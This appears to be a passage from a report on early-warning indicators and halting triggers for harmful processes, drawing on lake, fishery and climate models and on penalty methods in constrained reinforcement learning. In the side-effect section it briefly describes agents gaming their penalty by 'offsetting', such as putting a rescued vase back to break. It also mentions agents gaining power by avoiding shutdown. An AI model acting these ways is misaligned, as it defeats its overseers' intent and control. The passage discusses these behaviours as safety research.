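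Managers can cut angling quickly but restore the shoreline only gradually. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), a cut in angling could still prevent a permanent change ten years after the shift had begun, while shoreline restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift. The deadlines for the two actions were therefore about 55 years apart.

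The indicators rose strongly only once a shift had begun. That was early enough for angling if managers reacted very quickly, but usually too late for the shoreline. Carpenter explained in EPOnline's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009) that managers cannot act fast enough on lost habitat because the trees take too long to grow.

A better indicator could help with slow levers, but only if it gave warning several decades earlier. Biggs and colleagues suggested looking for critical indicator levels at which managers should act, rather than detecting changes in an indicator. Ideally, such a level would mark the point where the lake starts moving towards its other state. They also wanted faster policy processes. *Turning back from the brink* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2010) quotes Biggs as saying there is often a "discrete window for policy action".

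All these dates come from one model and would differ in another lake. The dependence on the lever is likely to hold more widely because it follows from the inequality, so the same alarm can be useful for one action but useless for another. A program that harvests fish can stop harvesting within days, but stopping a program that plans shoreline construction cannot restore the trees.

### How slow management and noise use up the warning

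Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, calculated how much warning managers would need in a model of a lake that turns murky as phosphorus accumulates. The phosphorus comes either from a factory pipe or from farmland, where it builds up in the soil before leaching into the water. They simulated three ways of responding to an alarm:

| Response | Wait before acting | Cut in phosphorus inputs | Time to complete the cut |
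|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | none | 100% | 2 years |
| Intermediate | 5 years | 90% | 10 years |
| Slow | 10 years | 50% | 50 years |

When the phosphorus came from the factory, even the slow response prevented the shift if the warning came 30 years ahead. When it came from farmland, the fast response needed at least 35 years' warning and the slow one at least 70, because the soil keeps releasing phosphorus long after farmers stop adding it, and the lake continues toward the shift in the meantime.

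Contamin and Ellison then tested how early six indicators could detect the coming shift, weighting late detections five times as heavily as premature ones. The two best indicators were reasonably reliable up to 40 years ahead when factory inputs were rising, but only up to about five years ahead when farm inputs were. The warning was therefore long enough in the factory case but about 30 years too short in the farm case, even with the fast response. Part of the reason is that phosphorus from soil varies with the weather, so noise increased as farm inputs rose.

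In a second set of simulations, a manager let total phosphorus inputs rise until an alarm sounded, then held them at a fixed fraction of their level when it sounded. Contamin and Ellison varied one factor at a time and counted the runs in which the lake shifted anyway.

| Factor | Safest setting | Middle setting | Riskiest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in inputs | low: 1.2% | medium: 21% | high: 53% |
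| Cut-off, in standard deviations above earlier spikes in the indicator | 5: 1.2% | 10: 19% | 20: 67% |
| Time for inputs to double | 60 years: 18% | 40 years: 19% | 20 years: 35% |
| Inputs allowed after the alarm, as a share of the level at the alarm | 75%: 2% | 90%: 18% | 100%: 69% |

Noise hid the signal and pushed lakes over the threshold after the alarm. The last row matters most for designing a halt. Holding inputs at their current level failed in about two-thirds of the runs, while cutting them by a quarter nearly always worked. With a 10 percent cut, an alarm 30 years ahead almost always came too late, even though the manager responded at once.

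These results are somewhat optimistic, because the model had no measurement errors. The low cut-off also looks better in the table than it would in practice, since the table leaves out the downside of acting too early.

Human delays can reduce the benefit of acting before a threshold. Martin, Schlüter and Blenckner (2020), in *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems*, modelled a lake polluted by 100 houses with poor sewage treatment, with a threshold at a nutrient concentration of 2.1. If the municipality acted at 2.0 and pollution began to fall immediately, the pike recovered easily. In a more realistic version, the municipality ordered the owners to upgrade their sewage treatment and they complied gradually. The pike then declined below their initial numbers, even though the order came before the lake reached the threshold.

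Late orders did more damage than slow compliance. An order about five years after the crossing led to a restoration time of close to 40 years, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Time is of essence when restoring ecosystems* (2020). Pressure from neighbours or enforcement by the municipality could make up for some of the delay. The greater damage from late orders favours automatic triggers, which mainly shorten the time before the order. But 100 house owners who received an automatic order would still need time to replace their sewage systems.

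### A halt that worked in a lake

*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (Pace et al., 2017) reports the closest thing to a direct test of a halting trigger, a whole-lake experiment. Pace and colleagues gradually fertilized one lake, left a second unfertilized and fertilized a third throughout. They set limits for the indicators in advance and stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when its indicators exceeded them.

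Algae growth quickly declined, and conditions became similar to those in the unfertilized lake, while the continuously fertilized lake developed a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, according to the University of Virginia. The researchers had set the limits beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the outcome, as they could have with old records.

Still, the experiment stopped the nutrients in only one lake, so some of the difference from the continuously fertilized lake could be due to other differences between the two. One halt is also too few to estimate how often such a trigger would fail or stop a harmless process. The experiment did not test whether the timing of the alarm mattered, and stopping the nutrients a week earlier or later might have worked as well.

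The researchers were causing the pollution themselves, so they could stop it at once. They needed almost no time to decide or wind down, so two weeks of warning was ample. The same warning would be of little use against phosphorus already in farm soil. In *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), Pace limited the claim to lakes where people can rapidly reduce nutrients or treat the algae, and added that "it would be better to reduce nutrient inputs from the start".

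Finally, the harm was reversible. If the alarm had come too late, the lake would have had a bloom, which is much less serious than losing a fish stock. A trigger for irreversible harm needs a larger margin than this experiment required, and researchers can hardly test such a trigger by letting some trials fail.

### Crossing the threshold briefly

A halt can sometimes succeed after the driver has crossed the threshold, as with the lagging fish stock. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, using a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. They assumed that the circulation would eventually collapse if warming stayed above 4 °C. In one simulation, warming peaked at 5 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The flow fell from 9 to 2 million cubic metres per second and did not recover. In another simulation,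 warming peaked at 6 °C but settled within 1,150 years, and the circulation recovered.

The size and duration of an exceedance both matter, and duration matters more. If the driver rises and falls along a symmetrical arc, the system escapes collapse when

E/D < 16·(τ/t)²

E is how far the driver rises above the threshold at its peak, and D is how far below the threshold it finally settles. The system's recovery time at that final level is τ, and t is the total time the driver spends above the threshold. The tolerable excess is inversely proportional to the square of t, so doubling the time above the threshold reduces it to a quarter. This rule comes from *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) and assumes that the driver changes slowly compared with the system's recovery.

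For the harvested stock, suppose c crosses the threshold at 2.604 while rising at one of the speeds considered earlier. The managers then turn it around and bring it back to 2. The rule gives roughly these limits:

| Rise in c per time unit at the crossing | Highest safe peak of c | Time from the crossing until c must be back below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00168 | 2.62 | 47 |
| 0.0168 | 2.70 | 22 |
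| 0.168 | 3.03 | 10 |

In the middle row, an alarm that sounds at the crossing leaves about 11 time units to stop the rise and another 11 to undo it. An alarm that sounds 11 time units later requires an abrupt cut.

After a late alarm, a halt has to push the driver well below the threshold and keep it there until the system has recovered. In the fastest case, the stock has shrunk to a little under 3 by the time c is back at the threshold, and it survives only because c keeps falling towards 2. The simulated Atlantic circulation also began to recover only after warming had dropped below 4 °C.

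In the 2021 study's models, ice caps and the Atlantic circulation could tolerate temperatures above their thresholds for centuries, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon could do so only for decades or even years. Warming that peaked at 5 °C and settled at 1.5 °C within 120 years spared the ice cap but destroyed the forest. An operator who wants to rely on a threshold being safe to exceed briefly needs to know how quickly the system responds. The average response of several systems is no guide if the fastest one matters most.

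The recovery time can be calculated from the same monitoring data as the indicators. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber estimate the recovery rate as 1 minus the lag-1 autocorrelation, divided by the time between measurements. This estimate is accurate only when the autocorrelation is close to 1. In the harvest model at c = 2, it overestimates the recovery time, and therefore the permitted time above the threshold, by about a quarter.

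Random disturbances make any exceedance riskier. If the driver stays near the threshold for too long relative to the strength of the noise, collapse becomes almost certain. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) found that the tolerable excess for short, large exceedances is substantially smaller than the inverse-square rule suggests. For example, a sudden burst of fishing removes fish in proportion to its size multiplied by its duration, so halving the duration only about doubles the tolerable size, whereas the rule predicts that it quadruples.

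Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues used very simple models, most of them with a single time scale, and treated each part of the climate separately. They note that connections between the parts could lower the overall threshold. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), a researcher named Lade worried that readers would take the study as permission to delay climate action for a century or more. The same misreading is possible with a halting trigger. The study's result is a good reason to cut the driver sharply when an alarm comes late. But an operator who plans to use the extra time has to know the threshold, the recovery time and the speed of the halt, and an error in any of them could use up the margin.

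## Overshoot and collapse when damage shows late

Some measures of harm change only long after the action that caused it. A fishing fleet's catch or a count of surviving species can look normal for years while the underlying ecosystem weakens. If the load keeps growing, it passes the level the system can sustain before anyone sees a reason to stop. This is called overshoot, and it can happen even if managers react correctly to every number they receive.

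### How a delay causes overshoot

In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson added a delay to the standard equation for a population growing towards a limit:

dN/dt = r·N(t)·(1 − N(t − τ)/K)

N is the population, K is the carrying capacity, and r is the growth rate when the population is small. Crowding slows growth only after a delay τ, for example because animals take time to reach breeding age. Growth stops when the population at a time τ earlier equals K, so the population keeps growing for a time τ after it passes K.

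Close to the limit the equation becomes simpler. If y is the distance from K, then

y′(t) = −a·y(t − τ), with a = r

Substituting y = exp(λt) gives λ = −a·exp(−λτ). A smooth return to K needs a real, negative λ. Setting λ = −s gives s·exp(−sτ) = a. The left side is largest at s = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ), so a smooth return is possible only if aτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that, the population swings around K. The swings keep a constant size when λ is purely imaginary, which happens at aτ = π/2, or about 1.57. They die out below this value and grow above it. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (2012) derives the same stability condition, aτ < π/2.

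The simplified equation holds only near K. In Hutchinson's full equation, the widening swings settle into a repeating cycle, according to *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019). Solving the full equation from a very small starting population gives these results:

| aτ | First peak, relative to K | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 or less | no overshoot | The population settles at K |
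| 1.0 | 1.28 | The swings soon fade |
| 1.5 | 1.88 | The swings fade very slowly |
| 2.0 | 2.9 | The population drops to 0.07, and the swings never fade |

The size of the overshoot depends only on aτ, the product of the growth rate and the delay. If software raises a load by 5 percent a week and crowding takes 40 weeks to slow it, aτ is about 1.95 and the load peaks at nearly three times the limit. To avoid any overshoot with that delay, growth would have to stay below about 0.9 percent a week, or about twice that if the delay were halved.

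These figures are a rough guide for other systems. *Periodicity in delayed self-regulation is a predator-prey process* (2025) describes how researchers have used the same kind of delayed feedback to explain oscillations in blood cells, ocean temperature and gene expression. But Hutchinson's equation leaves out the resource the population consumes. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) warns that equations of this type do not always behave like the systems they are meant to simplify.

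### When overuse destroys the limit itself

The carrying capacity K is constant in Hutchinson's equation, so a population that overshoots can always grow back. On a real pasture, too many animals can kill the plants or expose the soil to erosion, and the pasture then supports fewer animals. If each swing destroys a fifth of the remaining capacity and nothing regrows, ten swings leave about 11 percent of the original.

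Collapse can also come from a single overshoot. Let g be the excess of the load over the capacity, as a share of the capacity. The load falls in response to the excess of τ ago, at rate a, while the capacity erodes in response to the current excess, at rate b. For a small excess,

g′(t) = b·g(t) − a·g(t − τ)

Without a delay, the excess shrinks whenever a is larger than b. A delay lets the capacity erode before the load starts to correct. If aτ is at least 1, an excess that appears suddenly never disappears if bτ is at least 1 + ln(aτ). At aτ = 2, that threshold is bτ = 1.69, so the load can stay above the capacity even when the capacity erodes more slowly than the load corrects. Doubling the strength of the correction to aτ = 4 raises the tolerable erosion by only about 40 percent, so reacting more strongly to late information is a poor substitute for getting it earlier.

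Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, studied erosion in a simple model of a society. People extract resources from nature, store what they do not consume, and multiply as long as they have enough reserves per person. The population can therefore keep growing on its reserves while nature declines. With a constant capacity C, a lasting population is possible only if

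C + B > h > B

where h is the rate of extraction and B is what each person consumes when the population is steady. If overuse pushes C below h − B, that lasting state disappears. In the simulations, permanent damage to the capacity always led to collapse. Where the capacity could recover, even after a delay, the population could survive, and late interventions often prevented extinction.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

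The classic example of overshoot is a reindeer herd on an island in the Bering Sea. *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968), by the biologist David Klein, describes how the herd grew from 29 animals, brought there in 1944, to 1,350 by 1957 and about 6,000 by the summer of 1963. Nearly all of them starved the following winter. Klein counted 42 survivors in 1966, only one of them male.

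The herd had grown by about 32 percent a year. At that rate, Hutchinson's equation gives an overshoot if food shortage takes more than 1.3 years to slow growth. The reindeer had also destroyed much of their winter food by eating the slow-growing lichens faster than these could grow back. Between 1957 and 1963, the number of animals more than quadrupled, while the average weight of adult females fell by 38 percent and that of adult males by 43 percent. Counting the reindeer alone would not have revealed their worsening condition.

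Miller, Barry and Calvert disputed this explanation in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005). They found that Klein had compared the wrong samples when reporting a fall in breeding success, and that there were about 60 calves per 100 cows in both years. The animals' weight had fallen only from an unusually high level to that of mainland reindeer. In addition, a food shortage should have caused a decline over several years, but this herd died in one winter.

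Klein had reported extreme snow that winter, so weather is a partial cause in both accounts. The accounts differ on whether the herd would have survived the snow if the lichens had been intact, which nobody can now test. The steady calf ratio makes this a less clear example of overshoot, but it also shows that breeding success can look healthy a few months before a crash. Whichever account is right, a survey of the lichens would have shown more about the herd's winter reserves than the calf ratio did.

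### *The Limits to Growth* and its critics

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book by a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the ideas of delay and erosion to the world economy. One example was a simulated global phase-out of the insecticide DDT between 1970 and 2000. The amount of DDT in fish kept rising for 11 years after the phase-out began and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Controls that start only when harm appears would therefore let the harm get much worse before it eased.

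The group's computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the standard run, resources become scarce, industry diverts more and more capital to extracting them, and food production and population fall. Doubling the resources lets industry grow until pollution causes the collapse instead. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes overshoot and collapse as the model's persistent result. The model avoided decline only in a scenario where people both adopted new technology and deliberately limited industrial output and family size.

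Economists objected that World3 had no prices. According to *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021), Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen argued that scarcity would raise resource prices, encouraging people to use less and find substitutes. Solow also expected pollution to bring regulation and higher taxes. Herrington replies that taxes still do not cover the full social cost of pollution, and cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies amount to 6.4 percent of world output.

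The objection is strong for metals and fuels, because their owners profit from anticipating a shortage. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run had assumed. The objection is much weaker for damage that nobody owns and that appears decades later, because no seller raises a price in response. Delayed damage is also the part of the book's argument that matters for a halting trigger.

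Other critics thought the model underestimated technology. The book did include scenarios in which technology progressed faster than in the past, and these still ended in decline. But the scenarios also let growth continue until something stopped it, as the book acknowledged. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that this design makes every path based on growth end in collapse. That is a fair criticism of the model as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that fast growth and damage that shows late cause overshoot.

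### Fifty years of data

Herrington used the 2004 version of the model to compare ten variables in four scenarios with data up to about 2020. Each scenario scored a point for every variable it matched best, including ties.

| Scenario | What happens in the model | Best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Doubled resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
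| Rapid technological progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Deliberate stabilization | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

No scenario matched well enough for the other two variables. In both best-matching scenarios, growth stops within about a decade, but only one ends in collapse. The counts are little help in judging which scenario is more likely, because the two hardly differ before 2020. A model can reproduce decades of growth and still be wrong about what comes next. If damage shows late, data from the growth phase are a weak test of any theory about the collapse.

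Nebel, Kling and colleagues refitted 35 of the model's parameters to the data in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). This reduced the overall error by 18 percent compared with the standard run, although the fit for food and human welfare got worse. In the refitted model, collapse occurs between 2024 and 2030 because resources run out.

There are good reasons not to rely on that date. One refitted value puts an impossible 102 percent of working-age people in the labour force. Another lengthens the delay before pollution does harm from 20 years to 116, so the data don't seem to constrain the delay. Nebel and colleagues caution against relying on the timing of the peaks. They used carbon dioxide to represent all pollution, which they say may explain the later pollution peak. A blog post from January 2026, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, compared the refitted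 curve for industrial output with vehicle production and found that they no longer matched. Vehicle production is only one industry, but the slump the model predicts should have been visible by 2025.

### Catch rates that stay high

The cod off Newfoundland are a better-documented case of damage that showed late. As the stock shrank, the remaining fish gathered in dense groups, and the boats followed them. Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, found that the catch for a given amount of fishing rose while the stock declined. Pedersen, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem*, note that Canada's 1992 fishing moratorium was meant to last only two years.

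The harvested stock in the running example shows a milder form of this. When the stock falls by two-thirds, from 8.89 to 3, the catch per unit of harvest pressure falls by only 9 percent.

Catch rates are less misleading in most fisheries than they were in Newfoundland's. In *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) compared 297 sets of catch rates with research surveys and estimated that catch rates typically fall by 36 to 41 percent when a stock halves. An alarm based on catch rates would therefore usually go off, but later than one based on the actual size of the stock.

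Research surveys avoid much of this problem because they do not follow the fish. In the Newfoundland survey that Pedersen and colleagues analysed, crews trawled at randomly chosen places within each depth zone. The survey showed most bottom-dwelling species declining together, including species of little commercial value.

### Extinctions still to come

When people clear part of a forest, some species survive in the remaining patches for decades although their populations are too small to last. Ecologists call these future losses an extinction debt. Brooks, Pimm and Oyugi (1999), in *Time Lag between Deforestation and Bird Extinction in Tropical Forest Fragments*, studied patches of Kenyan forest and estimated that a patch of about 1,000 hectares loses half of its doomed bird species in roughly 50 years. If the half-life is constant, only about 13 percent of the losses occur in the first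 ten years.

A trigger based on a count of extinct species would then register about an eighth of the damage after a decade, and halting the clearing would not prevent the rest. *Extinction Debt and Windows of Conservation Opportunity in the Brazilian Amazon* (Wearn, Reuman and Ewers, 2012) estimated that past deforestation had caused the local extinction of only about 1 percent of forest-dependent vertebrate species by 2008. More than 80 percent of the extinctions expected from that deforestation were still to come. These model estimates depend on how the number of species changes with forest area. The delay also gives people time to restore habitat before the species disappear.

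### Collapses too slow to notice

Critical transitions can be slow. Hughes, Linares and colleagues (2013) argue in *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts* that many ecosystems change slowly and smoothly after crossing a threshold, so people easily miss or deny the shift while there is still time to reverse it.

The harvested stock behaves this way if c stops just above its threshold of 2.604. At c = 2.61, growth and catch almost balance at a stock of around 5. The stock takes about 100 time units to fall from 5.3 to 4.3, while the catch drops by less than 2 percent, from 2.52 to 2.48. The stock then falls to 1 in about 20 more time units. Throughout the slow phase, cutting c to 2.5 would still bring back a healthy stock, but a manager watching the catch would see no reason to do it. Regular surveys of the stock could detect its decline of nearly a fifth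 during this phase.

### Measuring the stock and its renewal

In each of these cases, the stock changed before the yield or the visible harm did. A stock's rate of renewal can change even earlier. In *Tipping point realized in cod fishery*, Möllmann, Cormon and colleagues (2021) measured renewal in western Baltic cod as the number of young fish per tonne of spawning adults. They found that abrupt changes in renewal always came before abrupt changes in the size of the spawning stock.

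The safe level of pressure also depends on renewal. Managers reduced fishing of western Baltic cod to record lows in 2016–2018, yet the stock did not recover. Möllmann and colleagues divided fishing pressure by the number of young fish entering the stock and found that, by this measure, average pressure in the recent period was the highest on record. A trigger with a fixed limit on fishing would have treated those years as safe. Warmer water had probably contributed to the poor renewal, so a limit that was once safe had become too high.

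Spawning stock responds late to fishing because young fish need time to mature. *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* (Blöcker, Gutte and colleagues, 2023) reports lags in the North Sea of three years for plaice, four for saithe and five for cod. Counts of young fish can show the effect sooner, but they vary a great deal from year to year. An operator would do better to use these counts for early warning and the spawning stock for confirmation than to rely on either alone.

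Stock estimates can be badly wrong too. Two-year-ahead forecasts of the western Baltic spawning stock were sometimes more than 60 percent too high. New data after 2014 also lowered the estimates for earlier years, from above the level at which managers should act to a level at which the stock could no longer reproduce well. A trigger that uses such estimates needs a margin for later corrections. A penalty based on late damage reports can also stay low while the stock is already failing.

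For an automated process, the equivalent of the stock is whatever it uses up, such as fish, groundwater or the spare capacity of a shared service. The operator should measure how much is left and how quickly it is replenished, preferably with a method that does not depend on where the software acts. For example, if a program sends fishing boats to the last dense schools, catches will stay high until those schools are gone.

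## Penalties that respond to late damage reports

Engineers can penalize a program for the harm it does instead of halting it. Under penalty-based control, the program maximizes its reward minus μ times the measured damage. It continues doing harm despite the penalty if μ is too small, and stops doing anything useful if μ is too large.

Nobody knows the right value of μ in advance, so the usual method adjusts it from the damage reports, raising it while damage is above a set limit and lowering it while damage is below. In constrained reinforcement learning, where a program has to keep a measured quantity under a limit, this is called the Lagrangian method, and μ is the multiplier. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to keep underwater vehicles within an average power budget. The method suits that problem because sensors can measure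 power use immediately and a vehicle that uses too much in one minute can compensate by using less in the next.

### Swings caused by late reports

Suppose software runs a power station's cooling pumps, which kill 30 kilograms of fish a day. The limit is 20. The operator keeps raising μ at k times the reported excess, but staff need τ days to collect and count the dead fish. If each unit of μ lowers the damage by g, the excess y obeys

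μ′(t) = k·y(t − τ), and so y′(t) = −gk·y(t − τ)

This is the same delay equation as for a population near its carrying capacity, with a = gk, so the excess fades smoothly up to gkτ = 0.37 and the swings grow above 1.57. With gk = 0.1 per day, the damage develops like this once the penalty starts:

| Reporting delay | gkτ | Fish killed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.3 | Falls smoothly, to 21 kg after 15 days |
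| 10 days | 1.0 | Falls to 15 kg on day 20, rises to 22 kg by day 43, then settles near 20 kg |
| 20 days | 2.0 | Falls to 5 kg on day 30, returns to 30 kg by day 55, and keeps swinging |

With a 20-day delay, the equation predicts swings that grow without limit. In practice they stop growing because μ cannot fall below zero. About every ten weeks, μ reaches zero and the damage returns to 30 kg.

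A smaller k prevents the swings but prolongs the harm. With a 20-day delay, a smooth return requires gk to be at most 0.018 per day. Removing 90% of the excess then takes about 72 days, compared with 15 days when the delay is three days.

The swings arise because μ is a running total, equal to k times the difference between all reported excesses and all reported shortfalls. Engineers call this integral control. When damage first drops to the limit, μ is still high, and it comes down only after a period of damage below the limit. The running total also keeps average damage within the limit even when damage swings widely. With the 20-day delay, the pumps kill an average of 18 to 19 kg a day, although the daily kill keeps returning to 30 kg.

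### Multipliers that react faster

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual multiplier is an integral controller and added the two other terms that engineers commonly use:

μ = K_P·(current excess) + K_I·(running total of excess) + K_D·(latest rise in damage)

The proportional term, K_P, responds immediately to an excess and drops to zero when the excess ends. The derivative term, K_D, raises μ while damage is still rising towards the limit. The three terms together make a PID controller.

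Stooke and colleagues tested it in Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn rewards for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. With the integral term alone, costs overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while rewards stayed high, and in a further test the derivative term removed the overshoot. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but μ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

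In the cooling pump example, by contrast, a faster multiplier makes the swings worse, probably because the lag has a different source. The robots' cost figures were up to date, but their behaviour took many rounds of training to respond to a new μ. A stronger reaction helps against slow learning but does little about late reports. Adding a proportional term to the pump example raises the longest delay at which the swings still die out, but only from 15.7 days to 18.2 at most.

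Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID multipliers also need careful tuning, and that settings that work for one task rarely work for another. Their method estimates and corrects for disturbances acting on the cost, and it starts with a loose limit that it gradually tightens. On a set of standard tests, it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74 percent. A loose starting limit is sensible in a simulator but would be dangerous on a real fish stock that might not recover from the first violation.

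Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, deal with late reports directly. In their method, an AI agent chooses among several actions, one of which is a safe fallback. Weaker models score each action, and the penalty grows with the difference between an action's scores and the fallback's. The multiplier rises after harmful outcomes and falls after harmless ones. If every report arrives within D steps, the total harm after n actions is at most

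αn + (a fixed start-up amount) + D

where α is the target rate of harm and one action can do at most one unit of harm. The share of harmful actions therefore still approaches the target, and the effect of the delay on the average fades as n grows. But reports that arrive 200 steps late allow up to 200 additional units of harm. That may be acceptable for minor rule-breaking, but not if one unit is a collapsed fishery.

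Overman and Bayati tested the method on text-based adventure games with immediate feedback. Without a penalty, 21.5 percent of the agent's actions in one game counted as avoidable ethical violations. With a target of 10 percent, the rate fell to 10.9 percent and the agent kept most of its reward. With a target of 5 percent, the rate was 6.2 percent, which missed the target because 100 steps were too few for the multiplier to settle. They caution that the method controls a long-run rate and is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

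*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes limits on cumulative cost as a natural way to handle delayed feedback. A late report still counts towards the total, so the total stays correct, but it doesn't show which of the program's many earlier actions caused the damage. *TraCeS* (2025) works on that problem by using labels that cover only whole runs to learn how much each step contributed to a violation.

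### Harm beyond the horizon

Even a perfectly predicted harm has little influence if it comes late enough. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, multiplying rewards and penalties by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. At that rate, harm 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, of its full value. Restoring its full weight would require making μ about 150 times larger, and the program would then avoid even trivial immediate harm.

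The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. For a program that acts once a day, 500 steps take well over a year, but for one that acts once an hour, they take about three weeks. An engineer who speeds up a program without changing the factor therefore makes it more short-sighted. Keeping the same discount per day would require a factor of about 0.9996 per hour.

Stooke and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up costs without discounting, which they could do because every run ended after 1,000 steps. In a process that runs indefinitely, an undiscounted total would grow forever. The operator could instead limit the average damage per day, or count late harm at the time of the action that causes it.

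### Averages that allow one catastrophe

A limit on average damage permits rare disasters. If the limit is 1 unit per season, a policy that does no damage in 99 seasons out of 100 and 100 units in the remaining one meets it. If 100 units of damage represents the collapse of a stock, the chance of losing the stock within 50 seasons is about 39 percent.

Results from a simulated car in *Sauté RL* (2022) show that an average safety cost can hide much worse runs. During training with a PID multiplier, the cost averaged about 14, but the worst 1 percent of runs had costs of 83 or more. The Sauté method instead includes the remaining safety budget in the information the program uses to choose its actions. With this method, the car earned nearly as much reward. Its safety cost averaged 0.22 and was zero at the 99th percentile, so violations were rare but still possible.

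Recent work replaces the average in other ways. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate multiplier for every state, so that safe behaviour in one situation cannot compensate for danger in another. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the peak cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a survival constraint with a signal at every step, which seems better suited to irreversible harm. Its methods substantially reduced costs compared with an unconstrained program. But in one task, a version with a fixed penalty weight either exceeded the cost limit or lost its reward.

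All of these methods still need a signal that arrives before the harm is irreversible. A multiplier for every state does not help if the damage from that state appears years later.

### Penalizing side effects before anyone reports them

Side-effect penalties do not need damage reports, because the program predicts how an action will change the world and is penalized for that change immediately. Designers have to choose a baseline (the state to compare with) and a deviation measure (the way to measure the difference).

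Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the options that an action destroys. For every possible state, they compare how easily the agent could reach it from its current position and from the baseline. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

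R is 1 if the agent is already in state s, decreases with the time it would take to get there, and is 0 if the agent cannot get there. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs a larger penalty than breaking one.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing the agent's ability to achieve other goals it might have had. The penalty adds up the changes across these goals, compared with doing nothing. It counts gains as well as losses, so the agent has no incentive to gain power by avoiding shutdown. The other goals can be random, and in simple grid worlds five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

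The choice of baseline has proved harder:

| Baseline | Comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes it did not cause, such as a person eating sushi |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses harm that is already on its way |

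The standard example of offsetting is an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive but can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would not save it, so the broken vase is part of the baseline. Designers usually add rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, with and without the latest action.

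Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use another example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* to show that rollouts still miss some late harm. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

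Offsetting is therefore good when the agent closes the door and bad when it puts the vase back on the belt. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that existing baselines allow either both kinds of offsetting or neither, and they consider the problem unsolved. They also note that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a program is driving a car on a motorway.

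Both problems arise with the harvested stock. For software that sets quotas, doing nothing means leaving the last quota in force. Suppose the software raises c from 2.6 to 2.7. A rollout of five time units predicts that the stock will be 0.47 smaller than without the increase, about a tenth of the eventual loss of 4.58. After that, the stepwise baseline includes the stock's decline, so leaving c at 2.7 adds no further penalty. Attainable utility preservation could also penalize a cut in c that rescues the stock, because the rescue is a large change from the default.

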